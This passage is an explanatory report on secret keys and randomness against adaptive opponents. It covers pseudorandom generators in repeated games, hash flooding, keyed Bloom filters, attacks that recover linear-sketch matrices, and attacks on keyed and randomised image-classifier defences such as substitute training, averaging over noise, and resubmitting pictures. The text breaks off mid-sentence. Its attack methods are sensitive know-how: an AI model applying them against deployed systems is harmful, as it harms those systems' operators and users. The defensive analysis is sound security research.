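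Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed in 1999 that any one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator, and that no generator can exist without one. To produce n bits, the seed can be as short as nᵟ bits for any δ above zero. With δ = 1/2, a million moves of one bit each would need a thousand-bit seed.

Budinich and Fortnow's main theorem follows from this. Players with feasible amounts of computing and such short seeds can reach an approximate equilibrium, in which neither could gain more than 1/nᵏ a round by switching strategy, if and only if one-way functions exist. If one-way functions don't exist, every way of stretching a short seed has a feasible predictor, which an opponent can use to win. Budinich and Fortnow's proof of this half assumes that the predictor works in every round, but Yao's theorem guarantees only that it works in one. Hubáček and colleagues later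 proved a weaker result.

The theorem has two limits in practice. It applies only when n is large enough, so it does not show that any particular 128-bit generator is safe. And nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Hubáček and colleagues call this the major open problem of cryptography, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. People trust real generators because experts who know exactly how they work have tried for years to break them and failed. A common design uses the seed as the key of a cipher such as AES, the most widely used, and encrypts 1, 2, 3 and so on to produce the output.

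A system that can out-compute its opponents can use an even shorter seed. Budinich and Fortnow show that a seed proportional to the logarithm of n is enough if the opponent's running time stays below a fixed power of n and the system can run for longer than that. The result also assumes that some problems solvable in exponential time can't be solved by circuits much smaller than exponential size. But a slightly more powerful opponent could try every seed. Whoever publishes a design can't control how much computing power its opponents will have, so a cryptographic generator, which has to withstand every feasible opponent, is the safer choice.

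### AI codebreaking in late 2026

People trust generators because attacks on them have failed, so a more capable attacker could undermine that trust. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of unreleased models at each company had revealed mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography used on the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they named no algorithm and are keeping their methods secret. Soghoian (2026) had complained the day before the announcement, in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, that the US government had not said which encryption was affected.

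In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He based this on a 2 December notice in which the US National Security Agency told operators to look for most kinds of elliptic-curve cryptography in their systems, but did not single out RSA, an older method.

If he is right, the discovery does not affect the usual generators. Elliptic curves and RSA are public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. It depends on highly structured mathematical problems, and attackers can exploit that structure. Stretching a seed doesn't require such structure, and most generators use symmetric ciphers (where both sides have the same key), such as AES, or similar functions. Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This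 Week?*, also guessed that the coming results would be more about public-key than symmetric cryptography, based on which experts had joined a new group to review them.

AI has made some progress against symmetric ciphers too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes a new attack that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found on a weakened form of AES. With a 128-bit key, AES scrambles its input in ten rounds. The attack works on seven and speeds up a known line of attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. It doesn't affect any system in use, but a practical attack on all ten rounds might let an opponent predict an AI system's later moves from its earlier ones.

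Cryptographers disagree about how likely that is. Matthew Green has argued that AI could vastly outperform people at breaking both kinds of cipher. Schneier (2026), in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, is more optimistic because cryptographers tend to over-engineer their designs. Green also saw a possible benefit, in a July comment quoted by Willison (2026). If AI attacks the new public-key methods before everyone has adopted them, the ones that survive will deserve more confidence. He said this would not apply if AI undermines all the hard problems or if "we live in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt". Minicrypt is the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a possible world with one-way functions but no public-key cryptography. Such a world would be disastrous for online banking, but a system with a secret seed would work just as well there.

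Weak public-key cryptography could still expose a seed on its way to the system. If headquarters sends the seed over a connection protected by elliptic-curve cryptography, an eavesdropper can record the traffic and decrypt it once he can break the encryption. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) explains that such recordings worry the National Security Agency because it wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. A stolen seed is useful only while the system still uses it, so operators can limit the damage by replacing it often, provided they don't send the new one the same way.

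### Games that need a coin for every round, and games that don't

Budinich and Fortnow asked whether their results hold beyond matching pennies. Hubáček and colleagues showed that in every two-player zero-sum game, the randomness needed for an equilibrium grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the players have unlimited computing power. If the optimal odds contain β bits of randomness, n rounds need at least nβ bits. A fair coin has one bit, and odds of 2/3 and 1/3 have about 0.92. The patrol at the two gates therefore needs about 335 bits a year.

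The odds have to be right every day because players in a zero-sum game can't threaten each other. At equilibrium, each side is already getting the worst result that the other can force on it. If the patrol became predictable on one day, the smuggler could take advantage of it and then return to his own optimal odds for the rest of the year, and the police couldn't punish him for it.

Hubáček and colleagues also considered what a feasible opponent could do if one-way functions did not exist. Their opponent plays his own optimal odds while he runs a learning algorithm on the system's moves. Naor and Rothblum had designed the algorithm for a related problem. Once it can predict the next move well enough, he plays the best reply. This works if the seed grows more slowly than the number of rounds, in any zero-sum game where neither side has an action that is always at least as good as the rest.

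However, the proof guarantees the opponent a gain in only one round. If that gain is c, his average over a thousand rounds rises by c/1,000. Hubáček and colleagues cite Neyman and Okada's proof that an opponent with unlimited computing power can win in proportion to the missing randomness in any repeated zero-sum game, but they leave open how much more than c an opponent with realistic computing power could win. So a world without one-way functions might be only slightly worse for some systems with short seeds, though nobody has shown this either way.

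Outside zero-sum games, threats can sometimes replace randomness. In one of their examples, Hubáček and colleagues add two actions to matching pennies:

| | Cooperate | Heads | Tails | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | −3, 6 | −3, 6 | −3, −3 |
| Heads | 6, −3 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Tails | 6, −3 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −3, −3 |
| Punish | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −4, −4 |

If they play once, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss a coin between heads and tails, and each gets 0 on average. If they play many rounds, they can both cooperate until the last round and toss a coin only then. If either stops cooperating early, the other plays Punish for the rest of the game. The player who stops early gets 6 instead of 3 in that round, but at most −3 in each later round. If he stops in the second-to-last round, he gains 3 and then loses 3, so it isn't worth it, and stopping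 earlier is worse. Each player needs only one coin toss, however many rounds they play.

Punishing also lowers the punisher's own payoff, so a player may doubt that the other would carry out the threat. Hubáček and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that believable threats can also keep randomness low if the one-round game has two equilibria and each player's payoff differs between them.

More generally, a constant amount of randomness is enough whenever each player has some equilibrium of the one-round game that is strictly better for him than the worst the others could force on him. The game between a fraud filter and a fraudster probably doesn't meet this condition, and some games that are not zero-sum don't either. In another variant, each player has a safe action that guarantees 0, and no equilibrium gives either of them more than 0. Neither player can then punish the other by taking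 away a better payoff, and both need a fresh coin toss in every round.

### What the guarantee assumes

A good generator lets the system choose moves at its set odds as if it had real coins, but those odds have to be right. A system that plays matching pennies at 60/40 still loses 0.2 a round, however strong its generator is. A generator can also handle uneven odds. The patrol program can read 32 bits of output as a number between 0 and 1 and send the patrol north if the number is below 2/3. Rounding changes the odds by less than one part in four billion.

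The proof also assumes that the system's moves depend only on the generator's output. Suppose a system plays the generator's bits except after two losses in a row, when it shows heads 60% of the time. An opponent who notices this can show heads in those rounds and win 0.2 on average in each, without breaking the generator. He would win just as much if the system used real coin tosses instead of the generator, so a longer seed would not stop him.

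Any system that responds to its surroundings can have rules like this, even if nobody wrote them down. If the patrol program draws its gate at random but has learned to go north whenever the cameras show a crowd there, the smuggler can arrange a crowd at the north gate and drive through the south one. Testers can look for such rules by replacing the generator with real coin tosses and trying to beat the system. If an opponent still wins more than the value of the game on average, the fault is in the odds or the learned behaviour, and changing the seed won't fix it.

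## One secret key kept in service: data structures and image classifiers

The smuggler can only watch what the patrol program does. Many other systems process inputs that their opponents choose, such as the names that visitors send to a web server or the messages that reach a spam filter. These systems often pick one secret key when they start and apply it to every input. An opponent can then send an input, study the response and use it to design the next one. For some simple data structures, researchers have proved that one key is enough to resist such attacks. Image classifiers that rely on a key have done much worse.

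### Hash flooding

Programs often store strings, such as user names, in *hash tables*. A public function called a hash turns each string into a number, which determines its slot in the table. Lookups are fast because few strings share a slot. But an opponent who knows the function can find thousands of strings that all belong in the same slot. If he sends 100,000 of them, the server has to compare each new one with all those already there, which takes about five billion comparisons instead of roughly 100,000. This attack, called *hash flooding*, can tie up a server with a megabyte or so of data.

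Aumasson and Bernstein (2012), in *SipHash*, proposed a hash function that also takes a secret 128-bit key. The function is public, but nobody can compute the slots without the key. They designed it to be a *pseudorandom function*, which means that an opponent without the key can't tell it from one whose outputs are chosen at random, even if he picks any inputs he likes and sees each output before picking the next input. If SipHash achieves this, strings the opponent chooses will spread over the slots like any others.

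As with real generators, the evidence that SipHash is secure comes from failed attacks. Its designers, Aumasson and Bernstein, invited other cryptographers to break versions with fewer rounds of scrambling. They make no claim of security against an opponent who has learned some bits of the key or of the function's internal state.

Adding a secret key to an ordinary hash function may not make it secure. Google's CityHash was fast and spread strings evenly, but it was designed without particular cryptographic goals, and Aumasson and Bernstein mention a practical attack that recovered 64-bit keys from it.

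A more recent failure let attackers cause collisions without finding the key. Node.js (2026), the project behind a popular system for running JavaScript on servers, describes the standard protection as a random seed that the program generates at start-up and mixes into the hash. In 2025, the JavaScript engine it uses switched to a new hash, and a configuration gap left some of the hash's constants fixed and public. An attacker could then generate many colliding strings without knowing the seed, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-27209 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. The seed was still secret, but it no longer affected whether those strings collided. Node.js temporarily went back to a seeded hash.

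### Bloom filters that withstand chosen questions

A *Bloom filter* is a compact record of a set, such as the addresses from which a mail server accepts messages. It is a row of bits, all 0 at first. To store an address, the program uses hash functions to compute several positions from it and sets those bits to 1. To look up an address, it checks whether all of that address's bits are 1. An address in the set always passes this check, while one outside the set passes only if other addresses happen to have set all its bits. Such a mistaken pass is called a *false positive*.

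A filter saves memory by allowing some false positives. For a false positive rate of ε, it needs at least about log₂(1/ε) bits per address, however long the addresses are. A million addresses at a 1% rate therefore need at least about 830 kilobytes.

The 1% figure assumes that nobody chooses addresses based on the filter's earlier answers. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) describes a spammer who emails his own account from various addresses and sees which messages the filter lets through. After a few tests, he may be able to predict many other addresses that will pass.

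Databases have the same problem. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) reports that crafted false positives can make lookups up to eight times slower in Meta's RocksDB and up to twice as slow in Google's LevelDB.

Naor and Yogev define security by a game. The opponent chooses the set, queries the filter up to t times, and then must name a new address that he thinks is a false positive. The filter is secure if he is right with probability at most ε, the success rate of a blind guess.

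They encrypt each address with a secret key before giving it to an ordinary filter. The encryption is a *pseudorandom permutation*, which gives different addresses different results and looks random to anyone without the key. AES is the usual example. A 128-bit key adds 16 bytes to the 830 kilobytes. On processors with built-in AES instructions, their version was essentially as fast as an unprotected filter.

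This works because an opponent could only do noticeably better than the usual 1% chance of passing by breaking AES. If a truly random permutation replaced AES, the filter would receive a random string for any new address he typed, so the address would pass 1% of the time, and his earlier questions wouldn't help. If he does noticeably better against the real system, his method distinguishes AES from a random permutation, which counts as breaking it.

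The guarantee covers only addresses that he hasn't tried. At a 1% error rate, he will still find about 100 addresses that pass in 10,000 attempts. He can use these until someone blocks them, but he can't predict others from them.

The keyed filter follows Kerckhoffs's principle almost exactly, because it stays secure even when an opponent can read its internal state, as long as he doesn't have the keys. *LSM Trees in Adversarial Environments* (2025) includes a proof of this. *LSM trees* are a way of organising data on disk, used by both RocksDB and LevelDB.

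Naor and Yogev also proved the converse. If one-way functions did not exist, an opponent could defeat every Bloom filter that saves a useful amount of memory. He would query many random addresses, and could then feasibly find a set and random choices that would have produced the same answers. The filter he reconstructs may have a different key from the real one, but if it gives the same answers on enough random addresses, it will do so on most others too. He can then look for false positives in his own copy without querying the real filter again.

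The converse also covers filters that change their memory or add randomness as they answer, so allowing either does not help. Naor and Yogev did build a filter that withstands t queries from opponents with unlimited computing power, but its memory grows in proportion to t.

### Sketches whose answers reveal the key

Keys are much less effective for *linear sketches*, which summarise a long list of numbers by a few weighted sums. The system picks the matrix of weights, A, at random once and keeps it secret. From the sums alone, it can estimate properties of the whole list, such as its length as a vector (the square root of the sum of the squared entries).

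Any such sketch must give the same result for some different lists. Suppose a list has three numbers, a, b and c, and the sketch keeps only a + b and b + c. The list (1000, −1000, 1000) then gives two zeros, just like (0, 0, 0), although its Euclidean length is about 1,732. If the weights are random and secret, and the lists are chosen independently of them, such a match is extremely improbable. But an opponent who learns which changes to a list leave the sums the same can produce a match at will.

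Hardt and Woodruff (2012) showed in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* that an attacker can use the system's answers to learn which directions the sums measure. He sends random lists, and the system classifies each as long or short. Because the classification depends only on the sums, the system labels lists "long" slightly more often when they happen to lie in the measured directions. One answer reveals almost nothing, but he can collect many of the lists labeled "long" and compute the direction they have most in common. That direction lies almost entirely within what the sketch measures. He removes it from his later lists and repeats the process until he knows nearly all the directions, then sends lists that the sketch can't distinguish from zero.

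The attack works on every linear sketch that is noticeably smaller than the list itself, no matter how the system computes its answers from the sums. The attack also needs only a feasible amount of computing, so cryptography cannot prevent it.

One example, from earlier work, is a ship whose radar uses a sketch to detect missiles. The attacker never sees the radar's output, but he sees the ship take evasive action and can adjust his next attack. The radar can't change its matrix between attacks because doing so would be inefficient.

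Later work has settled roughly how many questions such a key can withstand. In *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, Cohen and Stemmer (2026) proved that for a sketch with k sums and a fixed level of accuracy, about k² questions are enough to break it, up to a logarithmic factor. With 1,000 sums, the opponent needs on the order of a million questions to find a batch in which nearly half the yes-or-no answers are wrong, about as bad as tossing a coin. If he had to write all his questions in advance, a good sketch could answer a number exponential in k.

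The result holds as long as the system keeps the same matrix, even if it has unlimited computing power, knows the attack and all the earlier questions, and changes how it answers every time. More accurate answers reveal the matrix faster. If the system has to be right to within about 1/√k, or 3% for k = 1,000 sums, the number of questions the opponent needs grows only in proportion to k.

Known defences come close to the k² limit by making each answer less informative, for example by adding noise. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) describes another general method, from Hassidim and colleagues, which answers t adaptive questions by combining the answers from about √t independent sketches. A million questions would need about a thousand sketches.

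Operators could instead replace the matrix before the opponent has made too many queries. But as Hardt and Woodruff point out, computing new sums requires the original data, and the system may have kept only the old sums.

### What makes the proofs possible

The proof for a keyed hash table or Bloom filter relies on two facts. Any given input causes trouble under only a small share of the possible keys, and the system's answers don't help an opponent find the inputs that cause trouble under the key in use. The flawed Node.js hash lacked the first property because some sets of strings collided under every seed. A linear sketch has the first property, since it measures any given list accurately under nearly all matrices, but it lacks the second because its answers gradually reveal the matrix.

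This difference comes from what the systems have to do. A hash table or a Bloom filter only has to check whether two strings are identical, so the key can scramble everything else about them. A sketch has to measure length, so it must give similar answers for similar lists, and an opponent can learn from that regularity. An image classifier is more like the sketch, because it has to recognise a truck in thousands of slightly different pictures. It couldn't do that if the key scrambled the pictures as thoroughly as AES.

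A *learned Bloom filter* combines a trained model with an ordinary Bloom filter. The model estimates how likely an item is to be in the set. In the standard design, items with high scores are accepted immediately and the ordinary filter checks the rest, which saves memory. The games company Roblox used learned filters to cut the cost of some database queries by 25%. But Almashaqbeh and colleagues explain that securing the ordinary filter is not enough, because an attacker can alter an item until the model gives it a high score, or make small changes to a known false positive to find more.

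They built two secure versions from a design in which the model only sorts items into groups, each with its own backup filter, so a high score alone isn't enough to accept an item. They added keyed permutations and functions, and proved that the false-positive rate holds against adaptive opponents if one-way functions exist.

One version also withstands an opponent who may decline to guess. This is more realistic, because attackers can wait until they are confident. The opponent earns 1/ε for naming a false positive and loses 1/(1 − ε) for a wrong guess. At ε = 1%, these are 100 and about 1.01, so blind guessing earns 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 1.01 = 0 on average. The filter is secure if no feasible opponent can expect to earn noticeably more than zero.

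### Keys in front of image classifiers

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, applied Kerckhoffs's principle to classifiers. They put a step that depends on a secret key in front of a neural network and trained the network on that step's output. The attacker may know the architecture and the training data, and may see the label for any picture he submits, but doesn't have the key.

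In experiments by Taran and colleagues, the keyed step rearranged the pixels of each picture in a fixed secret order. The pictures showed handwritten digits and items of clothing and were 28 pixels square, so there are 784! possible orders, a number with more than 1,900 digits. The researchers reported that this worked against well-known attacks, and suggested giving every self-driving car a classifier with its own key.

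The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can't see the output of the keyed step, since with it he could easily find the key or train a replacement for the step. The second is that he can't train a good enough "bypass" in any other way. The enormous number of possible pixel orders only prevents him from guessing the key, so it supports neither assumption. Rearranging pixels also leaves the distance between any two pictures unchanged, so an alteration that was small before the keyed step is just as small after it.

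In 2021, AprilPyone and Kiya published a related defence, the block pixel shuffle, which uses a secret key to shuffle pixels within blocks of an image. It seemed to resist attacks until Rusu, Calian and colleagues at DeepMind tested it in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022). In line with Kerckhoffs's principle, they assumed that the attacker has the classifier's weights and training data and lacks only the key.

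Their attacker does not try to find the key. He trains a substitute for the keyed step. Call the published classifier f, the correct label of picture x y, and the substitute h. He leaves f exactly as it is and adjusts h to minimise

average of loss(f(h(x)), y) over the training pictures,

where the loss is a measure of how wrong the classifier's answer is. He now has a complete classifier that he can study on his own computer. He uses standard methods to find small changes that fool it, and submits the altered pictures to the real system.

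Rusu and colleagues measured *robust accuracy*, the share of test pictures that the system still gets right after the attacker has altered them. They set two alternative limits on the alterations. Under L∞, no colour value may change by more than 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Under L₂, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed 0.5, with colour values on a scale of 0 to 1.

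The block pixel shuffle classified 96.98% of unaltered pictures correctly, but 0% of those altered by an attack that trained a substitute, under either limit. The other attacks tried before that had left it at 69% under L₂, so it would have looked like a reasonably good defence to anyone who had not thought of training a substitute.

### LINAC

Rusu and colleagues also tested a defence of their own, LINAC, which transforms pictures in a much more complicated way. For each picture, it trains a small neural network to produce the colour at any position. A secret 64-bit seed determines the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the pixels. LINAC stops the training early and passes the activity of one of the network's middle layers, at every pixel, to the classifier. Rusu and colleagues published the code and the weights of the defended classifier, and were careful not to claim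 that it was robust.

Random guessing did not find a key that worked nearly as well as the correct one. In a test of 100,000 random keys with the published classifier, on batches of 100 pictures from CIFAR-10, the average accuracy was about 30% and the best was 57%. The correct key scored 93.08% on the full test set. The test covered a tiny fraction of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible keys, but it suggests that nearly as good keys are rare or don't exist.

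Sixty-four bits is still short for a cryptographic key. With the weights and some labelled pictures, an attacker can check guesses on his own computers and recognise the right one at once. At a billion guesses a second he would need up to 585 years, though each guess takes a lot of computation because LINAC has to train a small network for every picture.

The attacks that ignored the key did better. The table gives the robust accuracy that remained when the attacker prepared his pictures on various models of his own:

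| What the attacker practised on | L∞ (%) | L₂ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten LINAC classifiers with keys he chose | 75.64 | 83.48 |
| Ten models using a simpler version of LINAC that reconstructs the picture | 51.17 | 71.89 |
| One model with no key, trained to resist L₂ attacks | 39.20 | 71.92 |
| All 23 models of his own together | 37.04 | 68.41 |
| The published classifier with a substitute for LINAC | 35.32 | 61.23 |

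The substitute attack was the most effective, even though LINAC withstood it far better than the block pixel shuffle did. With the substitute in place, the published classifier got 95.35% of unaltered pictures right, slightly more than with LINAC itself. The attacker could fool this copy of the system every time, but many of the altered pictures did not fool the real system, perhaps because its boundaries between categories are more irregular than the copy's. Under L∞, the attack still made the real system misclassify about 62% of the pictures it would otherwise have got right.

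Even these figures may overstate LINAC's robustness. The bottom row doesn't include pictures that only the other attacks would have spoiled, so an attacker who tried every attack would do at least as well. Rusu and colleagues also assumed that the attacker couldn't query the real system while preparing his pictures. But a classifier in public use would answer anyone who submitted a picture, and Carlini and colleagues' test for a legitimate secret requires the secret to survive such queries.

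When Rusu and colleagues trained LINAC's small networks for longer and used their final output, which reproduces the picture almost exactly, accuracy on unaltered pictures rose to 96.91% and LINAC's resistance disappeared. LINAC therefore protects the classifier only by discarding some of the picture, which lowers accuracy by about four percentage points.

### Misreading an input without learning the key

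To break a cipher, an attacker must learn something the key protects, such as the content of a message. Someone attacking an image classifier already knows what is in the picture. He succeeds if the classifier misreads it, even if he has learned nothing about the key.

A Bloom filter's key determines which inputs it misjudges, so an address that passes by mistake under one key will probably not pass under the next. A trained classifier, however, has weaknesses that come from its data and its training, and many of them persist when the key changes. The strongest evidence is the attack in the third row of the table. It reduced the defended classifier's accuracy from 93.08% to 39.20% with pictures prepared on a single model that had no key, without using the defended classifier's weights. Nothing in the attack was specific to the key, so it would probably have worked about as well on a LINAC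 classifier with a different key.

Giving every self-driving car its own key would therefore protect the fleet only from mistakes that depend on the key. A tester can estimate how many mistakes depend on it without knowing any of the cars' keys. She trains several classifiers with her own keys, attacks one, and counts how many of the pictures that fool it also fool the others.

If the classifier's weights are public, they can also help the attacker get around the keyed step. The developer trained them on that step's output, so they encode what the output has to look like for the classifier to work. The attacker can use them to train his substitute before sending any pictures to the live system. The stored bits of a keyed Bloom filter also depend on its key, but *LSM Trees in Adversarial Environments* proves that reading them doesn't help the attacker. Nobody has a comparable proof for the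 weights of a classifier trained behind a keyed step.

LINAC's key also fails Carlini and colleagues' other test, which is that a key should be easy to replace. A server can pick a new hash seed every time it restarts, but LINAC's classifier averaged about 30% accuracy with the wrong key, so a new key requires training a new classifier.

### Robustness from computational hardness

None of this proves that keys can't protect a classifier. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, argued that a classifier may be secure even if adversarial examples exist, as long as they are infeasible to find, just as a cipher with a short key only has to be infeasible to break.

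They proved that this is possible for at least some tasks. Their construction starts with any classifier that small changes to the input can fool, and attaches a *digital signature* to each input. Signing a message requires a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly sign a different message without the private key. If the signature is invalid, the new classifier reports tampering. Otherwise, it gives the old classifier's answer.

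An attacker who alters the picture needs a new signature for it. He could sign it with his own pair of keys, but then he would have to replace the public key that comes with the input. Garg and colleagues store that key in an error-correcting code, so the original key can still be recovered after a limited number of changes, and replacing it would take more changes than the attacker is allowed. An attacker with unlimited computing power could forge the signature, which is short enough to change within his limit.

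The old classifier is as easy to fool as before, and the signature only shows that nobody altered the input after someone signed it. A camera that signs its pictures could protect the patrol from a smuggler who tampers with the video feed. It wouldn't help if he painted his truck, because the camera would sign a genuine picture of a painted truck.

Garg and colleagues also constructed a task for a classifier that must always give an answer. Attackers with feasible computing power almost never succeed against it, while attackers with unlimited computing power can make its answers meaningless. They describe these as existence results and leave open whether anything similar is possible for practical problems such as recognising images. Rusu and colleagues cite the argument as a reason to keep looking for keyed defences, and their own results show that the search was still far from finished in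 2022.

Computational hardness can also work against the defender. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) outlines a task from earlier work in which each input contains its correct label as a single extra bit, along with a protected code from which the label is infeasible to learn. An ordinary classifier can read the bit, but an attacker can flip it. To resist this attack, the classifier would have to learn the label from the code.

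Döttling and colleagues also question what counts as a small change to an image. A person might not notice a few altered pixels, a slight shift or a slight rotation, and no single measure of distance covers all three. They constructed a task that a small model can solve robustly if the measure that limits the attacker is known during training. If the attacker picks the measure afterwards, every sufficiently small model fails. In one example, a model of size 10¹⁰ is enough when the measure is known, but otherwise the size must be at least 2.5 × 10¹². A Bloom filter doesn't have this problem, because an address is either in the set or not.

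### A keyed detector from 2026

Researchers are still proposing keyed defences. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, use secret bits to detect altered pictures rather than to classify them correctly. Their system scales each pixel value to a whole number and rounds it to a neighbouring prime. A secret bit for each pixel determines whether the value is rounded up or down, so 38 becomes either 41 or 37. The detector compares the picture's nearest neighbours among the rounded pictures with its nearest neighbours in an ordinary neural network's representation. An attack tends to disturb the two sets of neighbours differently.

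On CIFAR-10, the detector distinguished altered from unaltered pictures with at least 95% accuracy for 12 of 13 kinds of attack, and with 85.7% accuracy for the other, blurring. Kaul and colleagues then designed attacks against the detector itself, assuming an attacker who knows the whole system except the secret bits. The attacker assigns probabilities to the unknown bits and looks for alterations that keep the two sets of neighbours consistent. Detection fell to between 84% and 90% across three datasets.

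That is much better than the result for the block pixel shuffle, but the attacks still made progress without the secret. An opponent of a keyed Bloom filter can't do that unless he breaks the cipher. The "provable" in the title refers to theorems about how far apart the two sets of neighbours must be, under assumptions about the network and the data. The theorems don't prove that fooling the detector is as hard as finding the secret bits.

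## New randomness for every query

Taran and colleagues' classifier and LINAC apply the same secret step to every picture. A system can instead use new noise for each query. It draws the noise from a published distribution, adds it to the input, runs the model on the result, returns the answer and throws the noise away. Old answers then can't help an attacker predict the next draw.

An attacker can still beat this defense without predicting any draw. He can look for an altered picture that the model misclassifies under most draws, or submit the same altered picture repeatedly until the model misclassifies it.

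### Attacking the average

An attacker who has the model's weights usually alters a picture in small steps, each time computing the gradient, the direction of change that increases the model's loss fastest, and moving the pixel values slightly that way. Noise disrupts this because every run of the model gives a different gradient, so a step that helps under one draw of the noise may do nothing under the next.

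*Expectation over transformation*, or EOT, gets around the problem by averaging. If r is the noise, the attacker looks for the small alteration δ that maximises

average over r of loss(model(x + δ, r), y),

where y is the correct label of picture x. He draws his own noise from the published distribution, say ten times, computes a gradient for each draw and steps in the average direction. He never needs the system's own noise. Evaluators now routinely add EOT to their attacks when a defence is random, as in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023).

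Early random defences looked strong mainly because the attacks left this step out. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) found that randomness worked against attackers who knew little about the system or only part of it. It did not deter attackers who knew all the parameters and how the defence worked, as Kerckhoffs's principle assumes they do.

DiffPure, a stronger defence from 2022, adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 69.04% when the attacker used one noise sample per step. It fell to 55.96% when the attacker averaged over ten samples, and to 48.93% with twenty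 samples and ten times as many steps. Averaging takes a lot of computation, and the strongest version of the attack took about seven days on eight high-end graphics cards for 1,024 larger pictures.

### Submitting the same picture again

The other method is to submit the same picture repeatedly, which takes almost no computing. Suppose the system labels the picture correctly with probability p on each try. New noise makes the tries independent, so the probability that all N answers are right is pᴺ. With p = 0.95 and N = 20, this is about 36%, so the attacker has about a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer without knowing anything about the model.

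*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. The paper compares the random system with a copy that uses the same noise every time. The copy is just as accurate on average, but it always gives the same answer to the same picture, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting that picture again.

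How much the attacker gains by resubmitting a picture depends on how the errors are spread across pictures. A system with 95% accuracy might be right 95% of the time on every picture, or it might always be right on 95% of pictures and always wrong on the rest. In the second case, resubmitting doesn't help him. Real systems are somewhere in between, and the pictures worth resubmitting are those that are hard for the model.

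It also depends on what an attacker loses when a try fails. A smuggler who picks the wrong gate loses his crates, but someone who uploads a file to a filter can usually upload it again without penalty. If the operator locks the account after three tries, the system in the example still has an 86% chance (0.95³) of being right all three times.

### How much the noise contributes

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps against attackers who have the model's weights and alter the input image. They took three published randomised defences, made a deterministic version of each by resetting the seed before every prediction, and attacked both versions on CIFAR-10.

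The first was *randomised smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. The random and fixed versions were about equally robust once the vote included around five copies, compared with the 100 used in the original method. The second defence adds noise and then adjusts the picture slightly so that a model scores it as more typical of the training data. Its random and fixed versions were nearly identical in robustness.

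DiffPure was the exception. Its robust accuracy fell from 88% with new noise to 83% when it alternated between two seeds, and to 67% with one. With three seeds it matched the original. Lucas and colleagues concluded that the robustness of all three defences came mostly from something other than randomness, such as voting or noise removal, and advised designers to avoid randomness where they can.

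For DiffPure, however, later experiments suggest that about two thirds of the measured robustness depended on hiding the random noise from the attacker. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, gave the attacker the exact noise that the system would use, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. An EOT attack without that knowledge had only lowered it to 59.3%.

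This is because the noise affects the purified picture about 170 times as much as the attacker's alteration does, in Yuezhang and Wei's measurements. The best alterations for two different draws of the noise are almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08. EOT raises the correlation with the best alteration only to 0.17.

Two things may explain the disagreement. The first is that Lucas and colleagues treated the noise DiffPure adds at the start as its only random part. But Liu and colleagues found that a similar purifier also draws noise while it cleans the picture, and keeps much of its robustness until the attacker knows both sets of draws. The second is that the attack in the earlier experiment was probably too weak. Its 88% is well above the 70.64% that DiffPure's developers reported, and Yuezhang and Wei cite a later evaluation that found 46.84%.

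Compression accounts for the 23.7% that remains when the attacker knows the noise, so this part of the protection doesn't depend on secrecy. For any one draw of the noise, the diffusion model moves similar pictures closer together, shrinking a neighbourhood with a radius of 1.00 to about 0.24. This also shrinks the attacker's alteration before it reaches the classifier.

The other part is real, but repeated tries easily weaken it. If the defense holds for 71.9% of altered pictures on one try, and the risk is the same for each picture, it holds for only 0.719⁵ = 19% after five tries. That is worse for the defender than if the attacker had known the noise. In practice the risk varies between pictures, so the attacker would need more tries to reach 19%.

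Randomness also makes a system harder to test. For deterministic defences, Lucas and colleagues propose searching a small slice of the possible alterations point by point and checking whether the usual gradient attack finds the same weaknesses. On one defence, the search found 95% of the pictures known to be vulnerable in those slices, while a single run of the gradient attack found 63%. The defence had made its weaknesses harder for the attack to find but hadn't removed them. When a system adds new noise to every query, a tester can't check a point with a single query.

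### A certificate with public noise

Randomised smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee, which is rare for image classifiers. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the version that Lucas and colleagues tested in 2019. It adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Suppose that a share p of all possible noisy copies of a picture get the label "truck", and p is more than half. Then "truck" stays the majority label for every altered picture whose Euclidean distance from the original is less than

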